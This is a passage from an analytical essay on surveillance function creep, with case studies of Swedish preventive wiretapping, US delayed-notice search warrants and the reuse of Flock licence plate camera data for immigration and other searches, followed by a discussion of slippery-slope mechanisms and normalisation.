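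The evaluation supports two opposite conclusions. A threshold that the Security Service can almost never meet makes the preventive power useless, which is a good reason to lower the threshold if the power is needed. But if evidence that meets the threshold would usually justify an ordinary investigation, the power may have added little in the first place. Parliament had accepted surveillance of people when there was credible evidence about them individually, and the difficulty of finding such people was a reason to question Sweden's need for the power as well as the threshold.

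The second example concerns signals intelligence, which is gathered by intercepting communications. In 2008 Sweden's parliament let the National Defence Radio Establishment (FRA) collect it from the fibre-optic cables that cross the country's borders. After a fierce public backlash, the government separated military intelligence from police work. The police and the Security Service could receive relevant reports from the FRA but could not direct what it collected.

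In 2013 the Security Service and the national police gained the right to direct the FRA's collection towards matters that interested them. To offset this, lawmakers barred them from receiving intelligence connected with ongoing criminal investigations. The government came to see the ban as impractical. If the FRA's reports suggested that a foreign group was planning an attack in Sweden, and the suspicion became strong enough for the police to open an investigation, the FRA would have to stop reporting just when the threat looked most real.

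Parliament removed the bar in 2019. Under the replacement rule, the police and the Security Service may receive the information but may not use it in criminal investigations, and as a "main rule" they should not pass it to the people working on them. The government's example was strong, because few people would want the FRA to stop reporting during a terrorist plot. But the new limit is harder to enforce, because an outsider can more easily check whether the FRA sent a report than whether a detective acted on something a colleague had read in one.

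The 2015 change fits the idea of a rollback well. The 2013 and 2019 steps fit it less well, since the boundary between defence and policing concerned the purpose of signals intelligence. That boundary was also never as clear as the government suggested. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, the European Court of Human Rights noted that Swedish law forbids foreign intelligence work whose purpose is to carry out law enforcement or crime prevention tasks. Yet one of the eight purposes for which the FRA may collect signals concerns serious crime. The court still found the eight purposes clear enough.

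An evaluation of a power is likely to be biased against its safeguards. The agency can list the cases in which a rule stopped it from acting and describe what might have gone wrong. The people the rule protected do not know that anyone wanted to watch them, so they cannot give evidence for keeping it.

### Swedish law since 2022

A November 2025 amendment, Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (2024:562) om ändring i lagen (2007:979)* (2025), rewrote the first section of the Prevention Act but kept the lower threshold from 2015. The section still requires a significant risk that a person will engage in the listed crimes, but accepts a weaker suspicion about someone who belongs to or acts for a dangerous group, provided that the person would knowingly support the crimes. It covers wiretaps, metadata, hidden cameras and the opening of post.

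The listed crimes include sabotage, espionage and terrorism. They also include corporate espionage and the unlawful disclosure of technical trade secrets, where there is reason to think a foreign power is behind them. These last two crimes are very different from political violence, although a government could reasonably treat them as threats to national security.

Sweden has also faced pressure to extend surveillance beyond national security. In a 2021 essay, *The ‘Ketchup Effect’*, Naarttijärvi called the country's electronic surveillance powers "extensive and still expanding". By April 2022, the authorities were considering preventive surveillance against organised crime. According to a strongly partisan account, Politsturm's *Swedish government to allow secret wiretapping*, a later government bill proposed extending preventive wiretaps to a wider range of serious crimes.

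### Depth, breadth and safeguards

Naarttijärvi sorts these changes by depth, breadth and safeguards. Depth is how detailed a picture surveillance gives of a person. Breadth is the range of people, groups and activities it may cover. Safeguards include the required level of suspicion, court approval and limits on sharing.

Surveillance can become more intrusive without any change in the law. In the 1960s, Swedish metadata surveillance meant recording the numbers somebody dialled from a landline. Today metadata can show where a person's phone was from minute to minute. Yet for decades lawmakers repeated, almost word for word, the assessment that metadata was much less sensitive than the content of a call. They changed their approach only after the EU's court treated the two as about equally intrusive.

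Most debates about function creep concern changes in breadth, which are the easiest to notice. People can understand a proposal to tap the phones of citizens as well as foreigners, and can tell whether it might affect them. Changes to safeguards attract less attention because they are technical. Very few voters will compare "particular reasons to assume" with "significant risk", although the difference may determine whether the Security Service can listen to somebody's calls.

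The axes overlap more than this division suggests. Lowering the level of suspicion required weakens a safeguard, but it also increases the number of people the Security Service may watch. The 2015 change therefore widened the law without adding any crimes to its list.

European courts have been the main constraint on government surveillance, but according to Naarttijärvi they tend to examine the safeguards around it more than they set outright limits on it. A government can therefore win approval for a broad power by adding safeguards. If it later removes them, someone has to bring a new case to challenge the change.

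Sweden's response to the *Centrum för rättvisa* judgment shows how slow this correction can be. *The terrifying expansion of Sweden's state surveillance*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the court found in 2021 that Sweden had inadequate oversight of bulk interception and poor safeguards for sending data abroad. The government then proposed changes that EDRi thought would make sharing easier. The changes would also let the FRA collect data with no bearing on Swedish interests if its cooperation with other countries required it. EDRi campaigns against such laws and is not neutral, but a new ground for collection plainly widens the FRA's powers rather than repairing the safeguards.

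### Delayed-notice search warrants in the United States

The Swedish history shows only what lawmakers permitted, but an American example also shows how often officials used a power. Federal agents who search a home normally have to tell the owner, for instance by leaving a copy of the warrant. A delayed-notice warrant, often called a "sneak and peek" warrant, lets them search in secret and tell the owner later. Congress put these warrants into federal statute in Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed six weeks after the attacks of September 2001.

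A judge must find probable cause for the search, as with any warrant, and reasonable cause to believe that immediate notice could have one of several bad results. Some are specific, such as danger to someone's life, flight from prosecution or destruction of evidence. The last is much looser and covers "otherwise seriously jeopardizing an investigation or unduly delaying a trial".

In July 2003 the House of Representatives voted to stop the government from spending money on requests to delay notice of a search. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) objected in a letter to the Speaker of the House. It called the power "vital" to catching terrorists before they strike, and said a suspect who learned of a search might warn associates, destroy a computer or bring an attack forward. Courts had granted 47 delayed-notice warrants by April 2003.

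In the same letter, the department also called section 213 "hardly an innovation". It wrote that federal courts had allowed delayed notice for years, in drug cases among others, and that Congress had authorised secret wiretaps as early as 1968. Section 213 replaced standards that varied between appeal courts with a single national one. The department explained that Congress had exempted the section from the act's sunset clause because it reserved that clause for new powers, so the appeal to precedent helped to remove a safeguard.

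*The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (2014) argues that delayed-notice search warrants are modern and did not exist when lawmakers drafted the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional rule on searches, in 1791. The department's own cases predated the 2001 statute but went back only to the late twentieth century, and some of them were narrower than the statute's section 213. One appeal court had required notice within "a reasonable, but short, time", whereas section 213 required only a "reasonable period", which judges could extend.

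Congress later tightened the rules on delayed notice. The statute, as Justia reproduces it, now normally limits the delay to 30 days and each extension to 90 days, though a judge may allow longer if the facts justify it. A law passed in 2006 also made judges report every request. The first full annual report, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*, covered the fiscal year that ended in September 2007. The office's *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* shows that investigators requested about forty times as many warrants in a year as they had in that first report.

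| Fiscal year | Warrants requested | Extensions requested | Drug share of warrants | Terrorism share of warrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 419 | 271 | 72% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 2,395 | 1,575 | 74% | 0.9% |
| 2013 | 6,480 | 4,649 | 80% | 0.6% |
| 2016 | 9,191 | 6,050 | 77% | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 19,666 | 12,616 | 70% | 5% at most |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 9,328 | 72% | 5% at most |

In 2021 and 2023, terrorism accounted for at most 5 per cent, because it ranked below weapons offences, which came third at 5 per cent.

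Part of the growth probably comes from better reporting. Judges in only 48 federal districts reported requests in 2007, compared with 92 in 2012, when the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 5,606 warrant requests. But the number still tripled from 2012 to 2023, when nearly all districts were reporting. The largest one-year increase in the office's count was from 9,191 requests in 2016 to 14,280 in 2017. Requests peaked in 2021 and have fallen since.

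In 2023 judges denied 73 of 16,987 warrant requests and 4 of 9,328 requests for more time. Prosecutors may bring only the requests they expect to win, so the low denial rate does not prove that judges approved requests carelessly. The time limits are also weaker than they look, because a judge can keep renewing a delay. In 2016 at least one request was for a 91st extension.

Truthout's *Peekaboo I See You* used the earlier figures to argue that officials had promoted the warrants as a counterterrorism tool and then rarely used them for that purpose. The counts support the second claim, since terrorism was the listed offence in 66 of 9,191 warrant requests in 2016. That number may be somewhat low, because investigators can pursue a suspected terrorist for another crime. For example, one of the successes in the Justice Department's letter was a case of money laundering and sanctions violations.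 Even so, the true figure would have to be many times higher to approach the number for drug offences.

The first half is less convincing. The statute, as published by FindLaw, allows delayed notice in a search for evidence of any federal "criminal offense", as it did in 2001. The U.S. Department of Justice mentioned "other serious crimes" in the first paragraph of its letter, and one of its examples was a secret seizure of more than 225 kilograms of drugs. Truthout itself quotes Robert Mueller, then FBI director, telling Congress in 2005 that the warrants helped against terrorism and "serious criminal conduct".

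This is not function creep under the working test. The officials who defended the warrants put terrorism first, but neither they nor the statute limited the power to terrorism, so the answer to the first question is no. The mix of crimes has also hardly changed, with drug cases making up 72 per cent of warrants in both 2007 and 2023. Investigators used the power for ordinary crime from the first year of full reports, and then used it far more often.

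Critics can still fairly complain that a legislator who voted in October 2001 was probably thinking about hijackers and had no reason to expect 17,000 requests a year, mostly in drug cases. The annual reports have since given Congress these numbers, but because section 213 has no sunset clause, Congress can keep the power without ever voting to renew it.

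## How data and equipment are reused: licence plate cameras in the United States

Sweden's parliament had to pass new laws to widen preventive surveillance, but often a new use needs no new law because the data or equipment is already there. The library in the earlier example would hardly have bought cameras to catch a bicycle thief, but it had them, and checking the footage took only a few minutes.

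### Volokh's street cameras

The American law professor Eugene Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). It is one of several kinds he describes, and it can happen without anyone changing their mind or citing a precedent.

In Volokh's example, voters consider putting video cameras on street lamps. In the modest version, the police soon record over the tapes and do not use face recognition. In the stronger version, they archive the tapes permanently and add face recognition. If cost did not matter, 20 per cent of the public would want no cameras, 20 per cent would want only the modest version, and 60 per cent would want the stronger version but accept the modest one. Volokh supposes that 30 per cent of the people in each of the last two groups would vote no because cameras cost too much. That objection disappears once the city has bought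 the cameras.

| What voters want in principle | Share of public | Vote for cameras alone | Vote for stronger version at the start | Vote for stronger version after the city has bought cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cameras | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras alone | 20% | 70% of 20 = 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Cameras with face recognition and archiving | 60% | 70% of 60 = 42% | 42% | 60% |
| Total | 100% | 56% | 42% | 60% |

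Volokh assumes that a proposal needs about 55 per cent to pass, because legislative procedure slows change. The stronger version would therefore fail if proposed at the start, but it passes in two steps. A later proposal to take the cameras down would fail, since only the 40 per cent who dislike the stronger version in principle would support it. The people who wanted cameras alone do worst. The first vote would have failed without their 14 points, so they helped bring about the result they most opposed.

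Volokh calls the numbers highly stylised. The model assumes that opinions stay fixed, that the stronger version costs nothing extra once the cameras are up, and that people who want cameras alone do not look ahead when they first vote. It also assumes that no constitutional rule prevents the stronger version and that the city has not deliberately bought cameras that cannot work with face recognition.

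The model also assumes that there is a second vote. American licence plate cameras fit the model's description of cost very well, but the people who found new uses for them mostly did not need approval from voters or a council.

### What a Flock camera records and who can search it

Flock Safety, a company founded in 2017, reportedly has more licence plate readers in service in the United States than any competitor. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a report by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, describes how the system works. The cameras are cheap, run on solar power and photograph every car that passes. Software reads the plate and stores it in Flock's central database. Police can search by plate, make, colour, roof rack or bumper sticker. They can also list the vehicles that visited a certain place, or find vehicles that often appear near one another.

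The system also immediately checks each plate against hotlists of vehicles the police are looking for. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), many departments use hotlists from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which sorts its lists by topic, such as stolen vehicles and missing persons. If a plate matches, the local police get an alert.

Each customer's cameras form a network. According to Flock Safety, a police department can share its network with one other department, with all those within a certain radius, or with departments across its state or the country. A department can join the national pool by ticking one box in its settings. The police in Renton, Washington, listed 91 organisations that shared networks with them directly, but their searches reached as many as 6,511 networks.

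A small town's cameras can therefore serve police forces with no connection to the town. DRONELIFE (2026) reported that police had searched ten cameras in Weber County, Utah, more than five million times since early 2022, and that most of the searches came from outside the state. Few of the out-of-state officers were probably interested in Weber County. An officer who searches the national pool for one plate searches every network in it. This costs the officer's department nothing extra, since the town has already paid for the cameras.

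### Direct access for the Border Patrol

Federal immigration agents have obtained local plate data in several ways. The simplest is for a police department to share its network with them.

In July 2025 the University of Washington researchers asked 48 agencies in the state for their sharing settings and search logs, and more than 30 supplied records. At least eight had turned on direct sharing with the Border Patrol at some point that year. Border Patrol searches also appeared in the logs of at least ten other police departments that had not explicitly authorised them. From early May to late August 2025, dozens of Border Patrol users made thousands of searches. Some gave "immigration" as the reason, some a crime such as money laundering, and others only "investigation" or "targeting".

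It is unclear how the Border Patrol gained access to those ten networks. The departments may have joined the national pool without realising that it included federal agencies, or Flock may have opened the whole system to the Border Patrol under an undisclosed pilot programme. Flock's spokesperson Holly Beilin told WAMC (2025) that the company had never opted a department into sharing it had not chosen.

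The departments' own lists did not reliably show who could search their data. Renton and Prosser listed no organisations from outside Washington, yet the Border Patrol searched both departments' data. Mount Vernon and Olympia also listed no outside organisations, and their logs contained no immigration searches.

Washington had no law on plate readers at the time, but its Keep Washington Working law bars police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. That bar counts as a stated limit under the working test, and the Border Patrol searched regularly for at least three months. Where anyone decided to give the agency access, they did so through a software setting, which falls far short of an open decision. The immigration searches were therefore probably function creep. The searches for drug traffickers were not, if users described them accurately, because the limit covers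 only civil immigration enforcement.

Illinois had a firmer limit. Its legislature passed a law in 2020 so that plate readers could help investigate expressway shootings, carjackings and other crimes, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). In 2023 it prohibited operators from sharing the data for use in enforcing immigration or abortion laws. Police from other states must also declare in writing that they will not use the data for those purposes.

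The Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, audited Flock in 2025 after police from another state allegedly used its system to look for a woman who had had an abortion. In August he announced that Flock had broken state law by giving U.S. Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, access to Illinois data. *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law* (Adams, 2025) reported that Flock disputed this and that the law sets no specific penalty. Beilin told the Illinois Times that Customs and Border Protection may have used the data for human trafficking cases or another purpose outside civil immigration enforcement.

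But Flock conceded part of the complaint. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote on the company's site that it "didn't create distinct permissions and protocols" to keep federal users within local rules. Giannoulias's office soon found that police in Forest Park had shared data with the same federal agency through a system from another supplier, Motorola, according to the Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*.

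The Illinois case clearly passes the first and third questions of the working test. The second depends on how regularly the border agency searched the data for immigration cases, and Flock does not accept that the agency did this. The case also counts against Volokh's prediction, because Illinois lawmakers narrowed the use of cameras that were already installed.

### Searches on another agency's behalf

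A federal agency without access to the camera data can ask a local officer to run the search. The news site 404 Media uncovered this practice in May 2025 using the search log of the police department in Danville, Illinois. Anonymous researchers had obtained the log through a public records request. It contained searches by police across the country because other departments could search Danville's cameras.

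404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* counted more than 4,000 statewide or national searches that local and state police had made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. The total includes formal requests, informal favours and searches that only looked related to immigration, so the number of actual immigration searches is probably lower. Officers entered "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) as a reason for searches under both President Biden and President Trump. But every search that explicitly gave "immigration" as its reason came after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, when the cameras were already in place and the new administration wanted more deportations.

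In Washington state, the university's researchers found one clear case of a local agency searching on behalf of ICE. On 23 May 2025, a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. Police from other states made thousands more searches of Washington data, listing reasons such as "immigration" and "criminal alien".

The two Yakima searches look like misuse. The thousands of searches by outside agencies were regular use, but it is harder to say whether they exceeded a limit. The Keep Washington Working Act binds Washington's officers, so a sheriff in a state that encourages cooperation with ICE may have broken no rule. Danville's data is a better example of a limit on use, because the Illinois law restricts the purposes for which operators may share it. A search that is ordinary police work for the officer who makes it can still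 be function creep for the city that owns the cameras.

In May 2026, San Francisco's police found that other agencies had obtained searches of their plate data through two intermediaries. California forbids police to share plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, and the San Francisco Police Department's *26-011 ALPR Data Searches* told officers that such sharing was disabled on their platforms. But the department had given access to the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a clearinghouse for police information. The centre gave access to the Western States Information Network, a federally funded group in Sacramento, and analysts there ran searches for agencies that could not have searched the data themselves.

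According to Mission Local (2026), those agencies included the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Idaho state police. The reasons they gave ranged from homicide and kidnapping to theft and poaching. The police said that ICE and its parent department were not among them. ICE could still have received the results later, since the IRS had agreed in 2025 to share data with it.

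The audit found 299 improper searches in about a year, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. These were 0.005 per cent of all searches of the city's network, which implies a total of about six million. Each improper search also went to at least 531 other agencies, so the problem was much bigger than San Francisco's share of it. The San Francisco Police Commission's minutes (2026) record the explanation that the analysts did not know the California law.

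This was function creep on a small scale. The limit was explicit, and nobody with the authority to lift it had done so. It would have been misuse if one analyst had done it secretly, but the analysts handled about six of these requests a week as part of their ordinary work.

### The immigration hotlist

With a hotlist, nobody has to run a search. One of the FBI's hotlist topics is called "Immigration Violator", and only ICE may add to it. The file covers people deported for serious crimes, but also people who have broken some section of immigration law. It includes plates connected with administrative warrants, which ICE's own agents issue without a judge.

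A police department that selects this topic in Flock's settings gets an alert whenever a listed vehicle passes one of its cameras. Flock told EFF that ICE does not receive the alert, although the local police may pass it on. By June 2026, 13 agencies had replied to EFF's questions about their settings. Some had turned the list on, while others used FBI hotlists without it.

The police in Sparks, Nevada, had turned this setting on, even though their public web page on the cameras named immigration enforcement as a prohibited use. Sparks is the clearest case of function creep among these routes because the department had stated the limit itself, the system compares every passing car with the list, and the change was made by ticking a box in an administrator's menu rather than by an open decision. Whoever ticked it may not have been thinking about immigration. The same setting would not breach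 a stated limit in a town that had never promised to keep its cameras out of immigration enforcement.

The hotlist check also covers more people than a search, because a single decision applies it to everyone who drives past a camera. To run a search, an officer has to pick a vehicle and type a reason.

### Protests, school places and loud music

EFF has also studied how local police use the system for their own purposes. It used records requests to collect data on more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies logged between December 2024 and October 2025. It found hundreds of searches connected with protests, run by more than 50 agencies. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 of these searches. In Tempe, Arizona, police looking for a vehicle in connection with a "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration appear to have searched for any red vehicle on the road during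 a certain period.

The hundreds of protest-related searches were less than 0.01 per cent of the 12 million searches. Some were for the protesters' benefit. An officer in Wichita, Kansas, for example, logged 22 searches about a tip that somebody planned to cause harm during protests. But in most cases the officers did not name a crime. Some of the agencies EFF studied had policies against using plate readers to monitor activities protected by the First Amendment. An officer at one of those agencies who writes only "protest" has given no reason to think that the search complied with the policy.

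The searches by Buford City Schools in Georgia were more routine. The district has about 6,000 students and is popular enough that some parents give a false address to get a place. Between January 2025 and March 2026, its school police ran more than 375 searches to check where families lived, over half of their total. EFF found that some of these searches covered more than 5,800 networks, though the district has little need for cameras in other states to check whether a child lives in Buford. A spokesperson defended the checks as a way to protect the school system for families who do live there.

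EFF also found that 26 agencies had used the cameras over noise complaints, some of them just about "music". Police in Ridgeland, Mississippi, were among them, and had also run searches about residency and job applicants' backgrounds. When the city installed its cameras, the police chief told the press that they helped to solve cases from "theft to crimes of violence".

EFF calls all this mission creep. Whether it meets the working test is less certain, because a police chief who gives examples of what the cameras are good for has not promised to use them only for those purposes. Many towns seem to have bought the system without setting any limit that would rule out using it for a noise complaint. Residents of such a town may well feel misled, but the town would have to write a limit before anyone could enforce one.

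### Why search logs are hard to read

Nearly all of these findings come from Flock's search logs. The logs record the reason for a search, but not its result, what the officer did with the result, or whom the officer told.

The reasons officers enter are often too vague to show why a search was made. About a fifth of the searches that EFF reviewed had a reason such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query", which could describe a murder inquiry or an officer stalking a former partner. EFF's count of protest searches includes only those that officers labelled as such, so the true number is probably higher. The publicity may make future logs less informative, because officers who read that "immigration" attracts reporters can write "investigation" instead.

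Labels can also make a search look worse than it was. In Davidson, North Carolina, an officer logged a search as "Employment Background". The police chief told EFF that this was a poor choice of words and that the officer was investigating a possible breach of a protective order, which a background check had turned up. A search labelled as being for Homeland Security Investigations is ambiguous too, because it might concern either a trafficker or a deportation. This federal agency has traditionally pursued traffickers and child abusers, but by 2025 it had reportedly diverted most of its investigators to deportation work.

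Flock presents the logs as the way for a department to check who is using its data. But when the University of Washington researchers asked the small city of Sedro-Woolley for its logs, the city replied that it had never run the reports, so no records existed. Five other cities refused to release logs of outside searches on the ground that they had not reviewed them. A log cannot restrain anyone if nobody opens it. (Whether logging can work as a safeguard is a larger question.)

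### The case for the cameras, and who controls sharing

Flock Safety's main defence is that its customers own the data and decide who may search it. Whether they help federal agencies is a matter for local law and local values, and in much of the country such help is lawful. The company also points to the crimes its cameras help to solve. In its reply to criticism in Washington state, it cited hit-and-run drivers, homicide suspects and kidnapping victims.

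Police forces make the same argument. San Francisco's chief, Derrick Lew, credited plate readers with helping to reduce crime, and told the Police Commission that violent crime was down 12 per cent for the year so far and property crime 23 per cent. These figures do not show how much the cameras contributed, because crime can fall for many reasons. Still, it is obvious why a detective would want to know where a kidnapper's car went. This is a good argument for having the cameras and for letting a neighbouring force search them in a kidnapping case, but it doesn't support checking a student's address across 5,800 networks.

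Customers have less control over sharing than claimed. Redwood City, California, examined about 10.2 million log records dating back to April 2023 and found 99 unauthorised searches. According to The Almanac, the city attributed 96 of them to Flock putting agencies in the wrong category. The city had earlier said it had no evidence of unauthorised access, but its police had been checking their own settings and not Flock's.

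The contract can also override the settings. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) reported that Flock's default agreement lets the company share data with federal and local agencies for "investigative purposes", even if a department has restricted the data to its own officers. This exception clause has a very loose condition, and the supplier can invoke it. Stanley, an analyst at the ACLU, found at least four changes to Flock's standard terms in the seven months to February 2026 that appeared to reduce cities' control further. Flock may not have used this right, and it says it never shares data without the customer's permission, but a city that has signed such a contract may already have given that permission.

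### Flock's safeguards since 2025

Flock has made many changes since the first reports. It upgraded the sharing settings for California in the spring of 2025, according to an email that Flock Safety (2026) sent to police there, and it has turned off national searches for all agencies in the state. In August 2025 it paused its federal pilots. It then put federal users in a separate category and removed them from statewide and national searches. It also said it would require officers to choose a specific crime when they search.

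By October 2026, Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) stated that data sharing with federal agencies was off by default. Federal customers such as military bases and veterans' hospitals can still arrange direct sharing with a local department if the law and the community allow it.

The changes seem to have ended much of the direct access that outside agencies had to California data. Lawyers in a class action against Flock claim that out-of-state agencies searched San Francisco's data more than 1.6 million times in seven months, before the changes took full effect. The 2026 audit found 299 improper searches in about a year. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the lawyers count every outside search and the audit counts only searches it could identify as made on an outsider's behalf. However, the different counting methods are unlikely to fully explain such a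 large gap.

The safeguards did much less to stop requests made through another agency. Flock's spokesperson said that authorised users at a California agency had made the San Francisco searches, that the software had worked properly, and that the logs had let the police find the problem. This may all be true, but it means that the software can block an Idaho officer yet cannot detect when a California user searches on that officer's behalf. A report published by the San Mateo County Superior Court found no sign that local operators were currently sharing data outside the state, but most had not documented how they controlled sharing within it.

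In August 2026 Langley announced that several optional controls would become mandatory for police by 1 January. The ACLU (2026) replied that many of the changes fell short, and that the threat to privacy came from the broad collection and sharing of location data by more than 120,000 readers. Mandatory controls should still help in departments that never looked at their settings, but an officer who wants to do a federal colleague a favour will be harder to stop.

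### Cities that ended their contracts

Many cities have already dropped Flock. The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had done so since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). The ACLU counted more than 55 in the year to July, according to Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026). The counts cover different periods, and Secure Justice opposes the cameras and has taken San Francisco to court, but the trend is clear in both.

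The Los Angeles police ended their contract in July 2026, at least for now, while they review concerns about the data, according to ABC7's *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract* (2026). Renton, where the Border Patrol had searched camera data without explicit permission, ended its contract on 2 November. The city had installed its 24 cameras only two years earlier, according to KIRO 7's *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract* (2026).

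Volokh's model does not predict that cities would drop their cameras. In the model, voters keep the cameras because the city has already paid for them. But cities often lease Flock's cameras, so they decide whether to pay again each time a contract is up for renewal. People's opinions also changed, while the model assumes they stay fixed. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) connects the change with the federal immigration crackdown. Voters who had accepted cameras for finding stolen cars could now see that they might also be used for immigration enforcement, and some decided they would rather have no cameras.

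Most of Flock's customers have stayed. Its cameras were in more than 5,000 communities in 2025, so even 214 departures are a small share. San Francisco has cut off the two intermediaries but is unlikely to end its contract, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026).

A city that cancels its contract may also struggle to get the cameras removed. Plymouth ended its contract after the cameras wrongly flagged a local journalist. Feder (2026) wrote in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract* that a month later the company still would not say when it would remove the cameras, and that the police chief had unplugged them himself.

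## Does one exception cause the next?

Sweden allowed preventive wiretaps for a few foreigners in 1973 and for a much larger group in 2007. American towns installed cameras to find stolen cars, and police later searched the data for immigration cases. In both cases, a narrow permission came before a wide one but may not have caused it. This matters because a council that believes one exception leads to the next has a reason to refuse even a sensible one.

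### The argument in four premises

Critics of surveillance often leave the causal claim implicit. Set out in full, it has four premises:

1. Lawmakers, or whoever else sets the rule, grant a first exception.
2. The exception changes the cost of going further, people's attitudes, the available precedents or the balance of political power.
3. Because of that change, a wider permission becomes more likely than it would otherwise have been.
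4. People who accepted the first exception would have refused the wider permission.

If all four are true, some people helped bring about a result they did not want. Public records usually show whether there was a first exception. It is much harder to know whether that exception made the wider permission more likely, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In the library example, staff looked for a lost child and later for a bicycle thief, but they might have looked for the thief even if they had never looked for the child.

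Volokh builds this comparison into his definition of a slippery slope, which covers any situation where a decision you might like ends up "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about" a decision you oppose. The two decisions need not resemble each other, and the change may be sudden. Because others bring about the second decision, a legislator who is sure she could stop may still worry about her colleagues and successors.

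A slippery slope is therefore different from function creep. A council could follow a slippery slope through a series of open votes, each announced as a change of purpose, which would be open revision rather than function creep. Function creep could also take an agency past a limit even if no earlier exception had made that easier.

### Attitudes, small changes and momentum

A first step can make the next one cheaper, as when a city already owns the cameras. Volokh also describes mechanisms that don't depend on lower costs.

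One mechanism is the attitude-altering slippery slope, in which people take the existence of a law as evidence that it is right. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* that police did not need a warrant to record the phone numbers a person dialled. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress considered letting the government track the email addresses people wrote to and the web pages they visited. The two sides argued about how closely this resembled recording phone numbers, but few people asked whether the court had been right.

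Volokh thinks this deference is often reasonable, since most people have no time to study police powers and assume that judges have. But people remember a simplified version of the ruling. The court had argued in part that callers know the phone company records the numbers they dial, because they see long-distance calls on their bills. That argument did not apply to web browsing, and by 2001 it had largely dropped out of the debate.

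Exceptions can weaken a rule. People can easily remember a rule with one or two exceptions, especially if they fall into an obvious category such as emergencies. As more accumulate, some people decide that the exceptions are now the norm, or that the rule never had much of a principle behind it.

A first step can also make the next one look moderate. Volokh cites an experiment in which people judged which of two cameras was the better deal, and half chose the mid-range model over the cheap one. When the experimenters added an expensive model, people preferred the mid-range camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a wide permission may look extreme beside a total ban, but like a compromise once a narrow exception is in force. Legislators may not choose the way shoppers do, although researchers have found the same effect in mock juries.

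Small-change tolerance doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Volokh's example is a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles. Few people own one, and nobody claims that the ban would much affect gun crime or gun rights. Most voters sensibly ignore it or defer to politicians and groups they usually trust, and anyone who fights it hard looks like a fanatic. Reporters have usually lost interest by the sixth or seventh such step. A series of small bans could therefore add up to something that voters would have resisted as a single proposal. This comes closest to the "imperceptible" change in Koops's definition of function creep. The effect is limited, however, because voters who defer to experts will also let a small change fail if the experts oppose it.

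Political momentum concerns how strong a movement appears to be. In 1991 the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, against the opposition of the National Rifle Association. Legislators can only guess how much defying a lobby will hurt them politically, and a lobby's recent defeat suggests that the harm will be smaller than they feared. Donors and activists draw the same conclusion. The next proposal can then gain votes even if nobody's opinion of it has improved. Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons in 1994 but let the ban lapse ten years later.

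Volokh supports these mechanisms with examples and reasoning, and writes that his analysis "cries out for empirical research". He lists six ways gun registration might lead to confiscation but finds only two fairly plausible. Both concern the practical or legal difficulty of searching people's homes.

### Normalisation

People may also get used to being watched. This matters especially in American law, because courts often protect privacy only where a person could reasonably expect it. Once a practice is ordinary, people expect less privacy, and the law may then protect less. Courts and lawmakers also tend to act only when a single intrusion does serious harm. Unlocking a phone with a face scan does very little harm, particularly if the scan never leaves the phone, but it makes face scanning a daily routine.

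The evidence for this account is mostly before-and-after stories. Google's camera glasses met a public backlash around 2013, whereas more recent smart glasses have attracted more excitement than alarm. People may have grown used to wearable cameras. The newer products may also be better, and stories like this do not measure whether the same people changed their minds.

*Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) gives a small piece of more direct evidence from a citizens' panel on a technology that uses fibre-optic cables to detect sound and vibration. Some members, especially in London, thought the technology would add nothing particularly new to existing surveillance, while others thought it added to a growing danger. Normalisation would produce the first view, but the people who held it may also have been right about the technology.

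The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, which she called the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. When engineers found a damaged ring after a flight in 1981, they studied the problem and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights brought more damage, and each safe return seemed to confirm the judgement. In time NASA came to treat such damage as normal, though its engineers had once considered it a fault.

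Vaughan worked from interviews and NASA's records, so she could follow the engineers' reasoning as it developed. Her evidence is much more detailed than the stories about glasses, but it comes from one organisation, which she studied because of a disaster. It also concerns a group that kept revising its own technical standard, so it is a better guide to an agency that approves its own searches than to a parliament amending a law.

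### Common causes and an Israeli experiment

The causal argument fails if something else drove both steps. In Sweden, both the first exception and the wider law followed terrorist attacks. The two measures were more than thirty years apart, so the precedent was not enough by itself, though no one can say whether the wider law would have passed without it. In the licence plate camera case, demand for immigration searches grew after a change of government, and the cameras only made those searches easy.

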